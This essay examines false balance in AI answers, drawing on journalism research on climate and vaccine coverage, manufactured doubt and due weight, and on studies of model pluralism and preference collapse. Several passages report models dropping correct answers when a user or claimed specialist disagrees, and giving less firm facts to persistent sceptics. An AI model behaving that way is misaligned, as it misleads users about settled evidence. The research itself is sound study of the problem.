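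None of these tests fully checks whether a question deserves a neutral answer. OpenAI's test comes closest, since it counts one-sided coverage as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". But the grading model has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, and OpenAI does not describe a poll or review of evidence to guide that decision. The test also has no category for false balance, so it doesn't specifically penalise a model for presenting two sides of a question that has a clear answer.

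Anthropic's test could reward false balance. If one user asks a model to evaluate the evidence that genetically modified food is safe, and another asks about the evidence that it is dangerous, an accurate model would describe much stronger evidence to the first user. That difference could lower its score for even-handedness. This matters less for persuasive essays, where the user has chosen the side.

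The measure of opposing views has a similar flaw. Anthropic treats a higher score as better, so adding caveats improves the result whether or not the question is open. The company has suggested that an ideal test might weight topics by current public opinion or another measure of their prominence. That would emphasize the disputes people care about, but it would not show which ones need a balanced answer.

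To check that, a developer would have to mix questions that deserve a plain answer with questions that deserve a balanced one, and mark the model down both for balancing the first kind and for giving a plain answer to the second. Fisher and colleagues' questions about human rights included only questions that deserve a plain answer.

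## What journalism learned about false balance

Journalists had to distinguish questions with a clear answer from open ones long before AI developers did. For years, many balanced opposing views on both kinds, and researchers have since measured how often this happened and how it affected readers.

### Why newsrooms adopted balance

Many American newspapers openly backed a party until the twentieth century. In 1870, almost 90% of the urban dailies that covered politics advertised their party connection, according to *AI's Political Architecture*, a Free Systems essay by the political scientist Andrew Hall. As printing became cheaper and journalism became a profession, papers began to compete on neutral facts as well as ideology.

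Balance became one of the new profession's norms. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, cite a standard definition of balance: reporters present the views of legitimate spokespeople for each side of a significant dispute and give the sides roughly equal attention. They also cite the explanation that balance often replaces checking, because most journalists, even those trained as science writers, lack the time and expertise to test a scientist's claim. A reporter who quotes both sides can publish the same evening without working out who is right, and neither side can easily accuse her of bias.

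In the United States, balance was also a legal duty for broadcasters. Under the Fairness Doctrine, which took effect in 1949, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required licensed stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. The rationale was that broadcast frequencies were scarce, so the market could not be relied on to give Americans every relevant argument. Critics said stations avoided controversial subjects so they wouldn't have to give time to everyone with an opinion. The FCC repealed the doctrine in 1987, partly because new technology had given people many more sources of news.

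The fairness doctrine sometimes helped the side with better evidence. In 1967 the FCC ruled that stations running cigarette adverts also had to broadcast the case against smoking. Tobacco companies were buying the airtime, so without the ruling viewers would have heard much more from them than from doctors. Requiring balance can therefore correct one-sided coverage, though it can also distort coverage that was already accurate.

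Newsrooms balance only some subjects. In *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), his book on coverage of the Vietnam War, the media scholar Daniel Hallin divided the subjects of news into three spheres. In the sphere of consensus, journalists take certain values for granted and feel no need to quote people who reject them. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, which includes elections and debates in Congress, they try to be balanced. The sphere of deviance contains people and ideas that the political mainstream considers unworthy of a hearing, and journalists ignore or condemn them. Hallin argued that coverage of the war became more critical largely because politicians in Washington had begun to disagree about it, which moved it from the sphere of consensus to the sphere of legitimate controversy.

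On Hallin's account, journalists follow something like a disagreement rule in which only disagreement among the political elite counts. A false claim can enter the sphere of legitimate controversy because a party leader makes it. Sound claims can be left out because nobody powerful makes them, which is a problem for small groups in particular.

### How often newspapers balanced settled science

Boykoff and Boykoff studied coverage of climate change from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They found 3,543 articles, excluding opinion pieces, that mentioned global warming, and read 636 of them, about every sixth one. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming.

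| How the article treated the human contribution | Share of 340 articles |
|---|---|
| Gave both sides roughly equal attention | 53% |
| Gave both sides but emphasised that humans contribute | 35% |
| Gave both sides but emphasised doubt | 6% |
| Presented only the case that humans contribute | 6% |

The timing suggests that politics influenced the coverage more than science did. In 1988 and 1989 most articles emphasised the human contribution. By August 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first report, balanced articles had become the norm. Scientists had not become more divided, but a small group of sceptics had become prominent, and government officials had overtaken scientists as reporters' most-quoted sources.

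The 53% figure probably overstates the problem in the early years. The IPCC's first report said the warming so far could still be largely natural, and the panel did not describe a "discernible" human influence until its second report, published in 1996. A balanced article in 1991 was therefore closer to the evidence than the same article would have been in 2001.

Boykoff and Boykoff also examined 367 articles about how to respond to climate change. They classified 78% as balanced between voluntary or cautious measures and urgent, mandatory ones. They counted this as bias too, arguing that scientists agreed mandatory action was necessary. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a blog post, accepts that newspapers misrepresented the science but objects that the study confuses what the science says with what people ought to do about it. The objection is right, because whether to impose mandatory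 cuts depends partly on how people weigh costs now against harm later, and climate scientists have no special authority on that. Balance was a reasonable choice for these articles, though it was a poor one for many of the articles about the science.

Inkstain's 2005 post *The Media and Climate Change* questions whether the coverage did much damage, since surveys repeatedly found that Americans accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate. But people can accept that and still underestimate how much scientists agree about the main cause. Counting articles also can't show what readers concluded from them.

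Newspapers have since improved. McAllister and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, repeated the exercise with 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. About nine in ten accurately reported the science on the human contribution to climate change, according to CIRES, the Colorado research institute where one of the researchers works. In the older sample, about 41% emphasised the human contribution or presented only that view. The comparison is rough because the samples cover different papers and countries, but the change is too large to dismiss. *Media coverage of climate change is becoming less biased*, in Cosmos, reports that some conservative outlets lagged behind.

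Climate change was also an unusually bad case. Merkley (2020), in *Are Experts (News)Worthy?*, analysed more than 280,000 news stories on ten issues on which experts largely agree. Most coverage matched the experts' views, and reporters rarely quoted contrarian experts, although this varied with an outlet's politics. Merkley argues that a preference for novelty and drama limits how often journalists report expert agreement. If so, readers might not know what most scientists think even if they never see a false debate between them.

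Coverage of vaccines and autism followed a similar course. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a study by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield suggesting that the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) might be linked to autism. Other scientists later discredited it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Sticking with the truth* (2013) blames balanced coverage for helping to keep the claim alive. Its figures, quoted in The Dish's *How Vaccine Denial Spread* (2013), come from a study by Christopher Clarke, which found that 60% of British and 49% of American articles on the subject between 1998 and 2006 were balanced. Clarke defined balance loosely, including articles that mentioned neither view. Among the rest, British papers were more likely to focus on claims of a link and American papers on claims against one.

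The Open University's *MMR and the media* describes British research which found that covering both sides gave the public the false impression that the evidence was equally strong. In the same research, the share of people who said they would choose MMR fell from 53% in April to 47% in October, according to a longer Open University extract. Balanced coverage may not have caused the drop, since people were also reading articles that took Wakefield's side.

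### What balanced articles do to readers

Experiments can isolate the effect of balance by giving people different versions of the same story. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, only claims for it, only claims against it, or something unrelated. Those who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines did not cause autism, and more likely to think that experts were divided. The second effect seemed to explain the first, since the more divided people thought experts were, the less certain they were.

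A similar experiment with 320 undergraduates, *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), found that readers of the balanced article were also less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children. These effects seem modest. Later researchers planning their own study used earlier work on false balance to predict an effect of 0.34 standard deviations, which is conventionally between small and medium.

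Readers in these experiments had no other information about what experts thought, so they might have been making the best guess they could. *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) ruled out that explanation by telling every participant exactly how the experts were split. Its main test used the opinions of a real panel of American economists.

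| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why median wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

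Each of the 393 participants saw one statement and the percentages for it. Some also read two short comments, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed, with labels that made clear how Koehler had chosen them. The comments should have made no difference to estimates of how much the panel agreed. But on the carbon tax and taxi fares, people who read them thought the economists agreed less than people who saw only the percentages did, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On automation and the minimum wage, where the panel was divided, the comments changed little.

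Comments affected perceived agreement differently on high-agreement and low-agreement issues, but the difference was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement that other factors left unexplained. Whether people saw the percentages before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement.

Koehler found the same pattern with films. In three experiments, participants estimated the overall scores of ten unnamed films, five that critics liked and five that divided them, from a table showing how many reviews were positive, mixed or negative. Adding excerpts from the best and worst review of each film made people worse at separating the two groups, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The effect was largest in the third experiment, where participants had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it. The average gap between their estimates for the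 two groups shrank only from 35.4 to 34.3 points out of 100 in the first experiment, but from 35.1 to 30.5 in the third.

In the third experiment, Koehler also asked participants how much the critics agreed across the reviews in general. Those who had read the opposing excerpts rated agreement about 1.1 standard deviations lower than those who had seen only the tables. So repeatedly seeing paired opinions may affect people's general impression of experts much more than their judgment of any one dispute.

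One possible reason is that people don't discount a comment enough for how it was selected. They know the dissenting economist was included because he dissents, but they still give his argument more weight than the 2% he represents would justify. Another is that seeing two sides moves people's estimates of opinion towards an even split. Koehler did not determine which explanation is correct.

Some other studies found less of an effect. Koehler describes one in which a dissenting expert's comment did not reliably change how certain the science seemed to readers, although references to conflicting studies did. In another study, reading two opposed articles made one issue seem more uncertain and a second issue less so.

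It is also unclear who is most susceptible to climate misinformation. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017) cites research in which it worked best on conservatives and had no effect on liberals. But PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* reports later experiments in which brief misinformation affected even people who strongly supported climate science.

### Can a statement of consensus repair the damage?

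One possible way to correct false balance is to tell people how much experts agree. Imundo and Rapp (2021) tested this in three experiments on climate change, reported in *When Fairness Is Flawed*. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even if they also read the consensus view and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. The estimates didn't fall among people who then read a statement about the weight of the evidence, and some of their estimates and beliefs moved closer to the science.

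This seems to conflict with Koehler, whose participants had precise figures and were misled anyway. But both results can be true if a statement of consensus leaves readers better informed than they were before, though less well informed than if they had read it without the contrarian. The statement's effect also depends on what else readers see. In the inoculation experiments, consensus information protected readers from false balance better than any other method tested, but an earlier study had found that explicit misinformation cancelled its benefit.

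Another method is to show the weight of evidence through the number of speakers on each side. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch tested this with 887 students in Germany (*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, 2020). The students read about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine, then watched a mock television debate with either three scientific advocates and three vaccine deniers, or five advocates and one denier. They rated their attitude to the vaccine before and after.

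The debate damaged support for the vaccine, and having five advocates instead of three made no reliable difference. The larger number still had no clear benefit in the third experiment, where every guest spoke and the same arguments were divided among them. Warning people about false balance beforehand helped modestly, explaining 2–4% of the variation in how their intention to get vaccinated changed. An advocate's direct reply to the denier's claims explained more, about 4–13%, and unlike the warning, it clearly helped people's general attitude to the vaccine in all three experiments.

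These results are a problem for any rule that indicates a view's support only by the share of space it gets. Schmid and colleagues varied the number of people rather than the number of words, so the parallel isn't exact. But most of their students could recall how many advocates and deniers had taken part, and still didn't treat the numbers as evidence. Readers may likewise not treat length as evidence when an answer gives two paragraphs to one side and two sentences to the other, unless the answer explains the difference.

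### Manufactured doubt

Balance also gave companies a way to influence coverage of evidence they disliked. From the 1950s, American tobacco companies paid for research and publicity that emphasised what scientists did not yet know about smoking and cancer, and pressed news organisations to cover both sides. A 1969 internal document from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson included the line "Doubt is our product." The companies needed only to keep the public unsure whether smoking caused cancer, not to convince people that cigarettes were safe.

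Opponents of climate policy adopted similar methods. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a draft plan that was leaked to the press in 1998. It came from a group from oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy organisations that had met at the American Petroleum Institute's office in Washington. The group proposed to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views, train them in public relations, and spend $600,000 on media relations. It planned to judge its success partly by how much balanced coverage it produced, measured as the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

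A campaign can easily manipulate a newspaper that looks for one spokesperson on each side, because it has to supply only one person. A rule based on shares of opinion can be harder to manipulate, depending on whom it counts. Suppose a field has 2,000 specialists, 60 of whom reject the main finding. If a campaign persuades 20 more, dissent in a random sample of the field will rise only from about 3% to 4%, even if all 80 appear constantly on television.

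Measuring disagreement among the public offers much less protection, because such campaigns are designed to change public opinion. Suppose 23% of adults doubt a finding and the model switches to a balanced answer at 25%. A campaign that raises doubt by three percentage points then changes every user's answer. On a gradual scale, the same three points would give the doubters' view only six more words in a 200-word answer.

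The new answers could then spread more doubt without any further spending by the campaign. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all adults ask the question each year, and the balanced answer creates doubt in one in twenty of those who had none. Doubt would rise by almost two percentage points in the first year if no doubters were reassured, though the balanced answer might reassure some. The risk is greatest where the evidence is clearest, because a truly open question already has dissenters without anyone paying for them.

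A developer can't solve this by ignoring all organised dissent, because campaigns for safer cars and cleaner air also hired publicists and recruited sympathetic experts. The funding behind a claim is a reason to check it, which means looking at the evidence rather than at how many people now believe it.

### Due impartiality, due weight and the weight of evidence

Broadcasters, encyclopedias and reporters have each developed an alternative to giving every view equal space. The BBC's rules require "due" impartiality, meaning impartiality adequate and appropriate to the subject, so a programme need not give every view the same time. In 2011 the geneticist Steve Jones reviewed the BBC's science coverage for the BBC Trust, then its governing body. He thought the coverage was generally good, but said that producers sometimes applied the impartiality rules too rigidly and gave marginal opinions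 too much attention.

Koehler recounts that the BBC then offered its reporters workshops on false balance. In 2014 the Trust told them to try to establish where the weight of scientific agreement lay and make that clear to audiences. But in August 2017 a BBC radio interviewer still let the former chancellor Nigel Lawson say, without challenge, that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous ten years. Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, ruled in 2018 that the programme had broken its rules on accuracy.

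Wikipedia's version is due weight, which requires editors to present significant views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. The policy explicitly rules out counting a view's popularity with the general public or with Wikipedia's own editors. So the article on the Earth doesn't treat a flat Earth as a possibility, however many people believe in one, though an article about that belief can describe it in detail. On genetically modified food, due weight means giving most of the space to the scientific reviews and using polls only to describe public opinion.

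The hard part is then deciding which sources are reliable. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, show how hard it can be to apply even a detailed definition of neutrality consistently. They gave four AI models a definition based on Wikipedia's policy, which included presenting significant views proportionally and not exaggerating fringe ones. The models rated articles about 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. DeepSeek's model rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Claude Opus 4.6 rated 25% neutral.

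When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition of neutrality from the prompt for a sample of 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. The models seem to have relied mostly on the standard of neutrality they had already learned. Biographies of politicians test tone more than the weighing of evidence, but the result suggests that pasting a due-weight policy into a prompt would not be enough to make models follow it.

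In 2005, the journalism scholar Sharon Dunwoody proposed weight-of-evidence reporting for reporters who can't judge the science themselves. They still report opposing views, but they also find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lie, and tell the audience. A story might quote a climate sceptic and add that about 97% of climate scientists disagree with him. Because reporters rely on experts instead of deciding for themselves who is right, the method can only be as good as expert opinion at the time.

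### When journalists close a question too early

Reporters who follow the experts create a false consensus when the experts are wrong or less sure than they sound. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Unmasking Certainty* (2020), the writer of the magazine's daily newsletter recalls a medical expert on cable news in early March 2020. The expert said there was little evidence that a mask could stop people catching COVID-19, and that they should not wear one unless they were medical workers, had symptoms or were caring for someone ill. The writer repeated this to friends and family, and some version of it to readers. Many health authorities gave similar advice. On 3 April, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began recommending cloth face coverings in public, and the World Health Organization broadened its advice in June.

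The expert had made two claims. "Little evidence" was a fair description of how few studies there were, but readers could easily mistake it for evidence that masks didn't work. "Should not wear one" was a recommendation that depended partly on a policy judgement, because hospitals were short of masks. Reporters who passed on both claims as settled science treated an open empirical question as answered and hid the value judgement in the recommendation.

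A disagreement rule would have caught the mistake only if it had counted experts internationally. American and European health officials mostly agreed in early March. But people in much of East Asia were already wearing masks, and later that month the head of China's disease control agency said Westerners were making a big mistake by not wearing them.

A second case concerns where the virus came from. In February 2020 the *Washington Post* reported that Senator Tom Cotton was repeating a "conspiracy theory" that experts had already "debunked" when he suggested that the outbreak might be connected to a laboratory in Wuhan. In May 2021 the paper removed both terms and explained that the virus's origins had not been determined when the article first appeared and still had not been. The paper had wrongly treated the opinion of some experts as a finding. It could have reported that most of the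 experts it spoke to thought a laboratory origin unlikely, which would have remained true wherever the virus turned out to have come from.

These cases don't support a return to equal space. Balance would have served readers better on masks in March 2020, but it served them badly on vaccines and autism. Both questions had experts on each side, so a reporter needed to look at the evidence to tell them apart. By 2002 Danish researchers had compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children in a group of more than half a million and found no link between MMR and autism. In March 2020 there were only a few small trials of masks in the community, none of them on the new virus. A report can avoid both errors by stating separately how many experts hold a view and how much evidence they have for it.

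### Do the same problems arise in AI answers?

Newspapers in the 1990s presented two sides on climate change. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether language models do the same when a user seems to want it. In July 2026, Cheon asked three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some questions asked about an established finding, and others stated a common myth as the user's own belief. Cheon kept each question the same but varied the user's attitude from neutral to strongly sceptical.

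False balance was close to zero at every level of user scepticism. On climate change, Llama's use of language asserting the consensus almost tripled with sceptical users, from 0.066 to 0.185 on Cheon's index, while hedging and phrases typical of false balance did not increase. The same measure rose by 0.054 for Qwen and hardly changed for Mistral. A separate judge compared pairs of Llama's answers and rated the one to the sceptical user as more assertive 63.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

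About half of American adults did not accept in 2014 that human activity was the main cause of climate change, and about a third did not accept evolution. A model that applied the disagreement rule to American opinion would have presented two sides on both subjects. These models didn't, even at the neutral level, so on well-known scientific questions they appear to follow scientists, or at least texts that report what scientists think.

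The results were less reassuring for vaccines and for longer conversations. When a sceptical user repeated a myth, Llama's use of consensus language fell by 0.050 if the myth was about vaccines but rose by 0.133 if it was about climate. Over five increasingly sceptical messages about climate change, Llama corrected myths more firmly but became less firm about basic facts, by 0.38 points on what appears to be a three-point scale. Qwen became less firm overall. Someone who keeps arguing may therefore get a less accurate answer than someone who asks once.

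Cheon's results warrant some caution. The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the results provide little evidence about how the much larger models most people now use would respond. The main measure counts types of wording rather than judging whole answers, and the multi-turn test used few questions. The paper also reports 135,000 responses in total, but its own breakdown adds up to 202,500.

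Other evidence shows that models can produce false balance. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. As Free Systems recounts, Gemini replied that both were bad and left the answer to the individual. Google quickly fixed that case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did something similar on most of Fisher and colleagues' human-rights questions. In Tang and Lin's experiment, models gave up correct answers when told that a specialist disagreed. Models may answer correctly on famous controversies such as climate change, which developers know to check, and still give false balance on less familiar questions with equally clear answers.

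The experiments on readers probably apply in part to chatbots. None of those described here used AI answers, but the balanced format that did well in Stray and colleagues' approval ratings gave each side a paragraph of equal length, which closely resembles Koehler's paired comments. When a question has a clear answer, there is no obvious reason why this pairing would mislead less if a chatbot wrote it. It could mislead more if users assume the chatbot, like an adviser, has already checked the facts. But a chatbot user, unlike a newspaper reader, can ask how many experts hold each view.

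False balance is also harder to justify in a chatbot than in a news story. Reporters on deadline balanced stories because they had no time to check the claims, but a model with access to the research can read several reviews in the time a reporter needs to find a second quotation. A chatbot could do more harm than a reporter, though, by presenting a false consensus. If a widely used model had repeated the early advice on masks, millions of people would have received it from the same source at once. A model also needs current evidence, because experts may have abandoned the consensus it learned in training.

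The newsroom experience suggests that an answer about genetically modified food should open with the conclusion that approved foods are safe to eat, say what kind of evidence supports it, and address people's doubts directly instead of giving doubters their own section. An answer about the minimum wage can safely be more balanced, because the economists in Koehler's study split 38% to 36% on it, and reading one comment from each side barely changed how divided people thought the economists were.

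## What happens to minority views

A rule that makes AI answers more neutral as measured disagreement rises can give dissenters too little room, whereas journalists who balanced their coverage of settled science gave a few dissenters too much. When few people dissent, an answer from a model with a cut-off gives the majority's view plainly, and one from a model with a gradual scale may give the minority only a few words. That is the right result for people who believe the Earth is flat, but a poll records the same low disagreement when the dissenters have noticed something everyone else has missed, or when they are the people a decision affects most.

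### A view held by 4% of a country

A hypothetical country of ten million adults is debating whether to let religious communities slaughter animals without stunning them first. One community that follows this practice makes up 3% of adults, and 80% of its members want the law to allow it, compared with fewer than 2% of everyone else. That comes to 240,000 supporters inside the community and 160,000 outside it, or 4% of all adults.

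| | Counting the whole country | Counting only the community |
|---|---|---|
| Support an exemption | 4% | 80% |
| Outside the largest camp | 4% | 20% |
| Answer with a 25% cut-off | A plain no | A plain yes |
| Supporters' space on a gradual scale | 8 words out of 200 | 160 words out of 200 |

Eight words are enough for "Some religious groups say their faith requires it" but not for an explanation. Counting only the community errs the other way, because the model would answer yes although 96% of the country does not support an exemption, and neither do 60,000 members of the community itself. With the cut-off, neither count produces a balanced answer, even though the community and the rest of the country sharply disagree.

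A developer could find such conflicts by breaking the results down by group, but this takes a larger poll. A national sample of 1,000 would include only about 30 members of the community, too few for a reliable figure. Pollsters usually interview extra people from small groups and give each of them less weight in the national total.

### Scientific, moral and community minorities

The space a minority view deserves depends partly on what kind of view it is. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, but two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, suspected a bacterium. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of it, and his stomach became inflamed. Later trials showed that ulcers seldom came back after antibiotics, and Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005. If an AI model had based its answers on a poll of specialists in 1984, patients would have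 read, without any hedging, that bacteria had nothing to do with ulcers.

In 1987 the American virologist Peter Duesberg began arguing that HIV does not cause AIDS. He had strong credentials and few allies, but the evidence contradicted him. People who caught HIV from blood transfusions developed AIDS, and drugs that suppressed the virus kept patients alive. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, nevertheless took the dissenters seriously, and his government delayed treatment. Harvard researchers later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths.

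Counting supporters would not have shown that Marshall was right about ulcers and Duesberg was wrong about AIDS. A model could have distinguished them by following the tests of each hypothesis and giving it more or less space as results came in. Likewise, any space given to the 12% of scientists who did not tell Pew that genetically modified food was safe should depend on the studies they can cite.

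Moral minorities have no equivalent of the antibiotic trials. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery and took it to their local Quaker meeting. Higher Quaker bodies declined to act on it, and Philadelphia's Quakers did not forbid their members to own slaves until 1776. A poll of colonists in 1688 would have found hardly any support for the protest. But the four men appealed to a principle their opponents already accepted, that people should treat others as they want to be treated. A model that examined arguments as well as counting supporters would have had a reason to include theirs.

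A view does not deserve space just because few people hold it. The settlers' protest deserved space because it rested on a widely shared principle and concerned people who bore the harm but had no say. People who defend slavery today are also a tiny moral minority, but their position meets neither condition.

A community's view of its own affairs matters even if it is never vindicated. In the slaughter example, members know best what the practice means to them and what they would lose under a ban. They have no special knowledge of how much pain the animals feel, which is a question for veterinary scientists. Their view also doesn't settle whether it is acceptable to harm an animal, or a child, for the sake of a practice. A model should therefore report their reasons fully and attribute them, without treating the community's majority view as the answer.

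### Mill's argument and its limits

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic case for hearing unpopular opinions. A rejected opinion may be true, and people who silence it assume they cannot be wrong. It may also contain part of the truth. Even if it is entirely false, people who never hear the accepted view challenged tend to forget the reasons for it and hold it as a prejudice. Mill wanted them to hear opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form", a phrase Stray and colleagues cite to support giving both sides of a dispute. His argument goes further than their two-paragraph format, because it applies equally to an opinion that only one person holds.

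One objection to including minority views is that most fringe claims about facts are false and readers have limited attention. Suppose one in 50 fringe medical claims turns out to be right. A model that gave 40 words to each of five such claims would fill a 200-word answer without mentioning the standard treatment, and there would be about a 90% chance that all five were wrong. Mill himself thought that in mathematics all the arguments are on one side. He saw much more need for opposing arguments in morals, religion and politics.

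Mill was also writing mainly about silencing people through law or social pressure. Leaving a view out of a short answer is much milder, since its supporters can still publish it and the user can look elsewhere. The difference matters less if most people rely on a few chatbots that all leave out the same views.

### Do different models make the same arguments?

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how varied models' arguments are. They collected 1,039 short essays that invited writers had contributed to 195 *New York Times* online debates, and asked five models from different companies to answer the same questions. Another model identified each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped. Kim and colleagues called an argument unique if it overlapped with no other in the same group and debate. They adjusted for group size, because a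 larger group is more likely to contain a match.

| Source | Unique among human arguments | Unique among models' arguments |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* debates | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| *Boston Review* forums (longer essays) | 78.6% | 18.4% |

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models answered that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. Others wrote about religious purification rituals or how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures.

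The 3.4% figure makes models look narrower than they are. Kim and colleagues sampled several essays from each model but compared only the main argument that best represented them, so an unusual argument in a single essay did not count. Editors presumably also invite contributors who will say different things, which would make the human essays more varied than a random sample of opinion. The researchers also point out that a unique argument is not necessarily a good one.

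Kim and colleagues also asked each of five models for a set of essays that varied as widely as possible. Each model reproduced only 50–55% of the distinct human arguments. All five together reproduced 98.1% of the arguments that several writers had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single writer had made. Part of this gap is unsurprising, since an argument that occurs to several people is easier to think of, but it still means that asking for variety works least well for the rarest arguments.

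On questions with two clear sides, the models' ordinary essays usually took a side. Only 9.4% took none, compared with 7.2% of the human essays. The models took a strong position less often than people did, in 63.4% of essays compared with 76.1%. So a model can leave out unusual arguments and still take a side, by taking the same moderate position every time.

### How many perspectives does an answer cover?

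Essays are a harsh test of whether a model covers different viewpoints, because an essay has to argue for something. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead tested ordinary answers to 60 questions about values and politics. Each of the 1,208 American participants wrote a view on three of the questions, voted on other people's statements and rated how well answers from eight models represented their own perspective. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

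The score is the share of viewpoints that an answer covers. The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that represented only the largest, held by about 61% of people, and a mixed position held by about 5% would score 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, and would give the same answer about 0.66. The weighted score therefore falls much less when an answer leaves out small groups.

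| | Viewpoints count equally | Weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| All eight models' answers combined | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| One viewpoint per question (the largest, for the weighted score) | 0.17 | 0.52 |

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on the equal version, so a typical answer left people with most viewpoints feeling unrepresented. Every model except DeepSeek V3 had a weighted score no higher than that of an imaginary answer that satisfied only the largest group, so these models often failed to satisfy that group too. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in large groups may disagree more about whether an answer represents them. The models are now more than a year old.

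Coverage and perceived neutrality were negatively correlated (−0.41), but across only seven models, too few to rule out chance. A negative relationship is still plausible, because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out everyone who is not near the centre. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on the political questions, yet ranked as the second most slanted model in a separate study of perceived bias.

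Training only for coverage would encourage a model to list every position it could invent. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends also measuring validity, the share of views in an answer that people hold or regard as defensible. If people hold five views and a model lists ten, including four of the five, its coverage is 80% but its validity is 40%. When Kim and colleagues asked models for varied essays, 48% to 60% of each model's arguments matched one from a human writer in the same debate. Some of the unmatched arguments may have supporters elsewhere, since each debate had only about five human writers.

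More direct evidence that minorities are disadvantaged comes from models' summaries of public consultations. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test with 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. The summaries represented people who thought they were in the minority less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. Randomly chosen groups of a similar size differed by no more than 0.002, so the gaps are probably real, though small. The scores came from an automated judge that agreed only moderately with people.

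A model that gives only the most popular answer can leave out large minorities too. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that in 56.8% of the question-and-country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, no answer had more than 60% support. In those cases, such a model would omit the views of at least 40% of respondents.

### Does training narrow the range?

Developers often train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the standard theory, the probability that the trained model gives an answer is proportional to *p*₀*e*^(*βr*). Here *p*₀ is the answer's probability before this training, *r* is its reward, and *β* is larger when training lets the model move further from where it started.

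Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and 55% of raters prefer the first. The usual way of turning votes into rewards gives the first answer an advantage of ln(55 ÷ 45), or about 0.2. Training multiplies this advantage by a weight, *β*. When *β* is 1, the trained model gives the first answer 55% of the time, which matches the raters. When *β* is 10, the figure is 88%, and when *β* is 20, it is 98%. If only 4% of raters prefer the second answer, its share falls from 4% to about 0.2% when *β* rises from 1 to 2. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this narrowing preference collapse.

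Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer's *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) found that training a model to favour one view can also make it worse at expressing the other on request. They trained three models to favour one side in everyday decisions where cultural values conflict, such as individual choice and loyalty to a group. The models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions. With further training, they became less able to answer from the other side even when explicitly told to, including on topics left out of the training.

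In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which of two answers expressed the view it was supposed to take. Training it further on that task alone restored much of the lost ability. Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their training one-sided, whereas companies train for many aims at once, so the effect may be weaker in commercial models. Where it does occur, a user who asks for an answer from within her own tradition could get the majority's view instead.

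Preference training is not always the main cause of the narrowing. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced how much variety models lost at each stage, using the Olmo 3 family, whose developers publish the intermediate versions. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning and averaged the results over 15 tasks.

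| Stage | Reasoning version | Standard version |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62% | −38% |
| Learning from preferred answers | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
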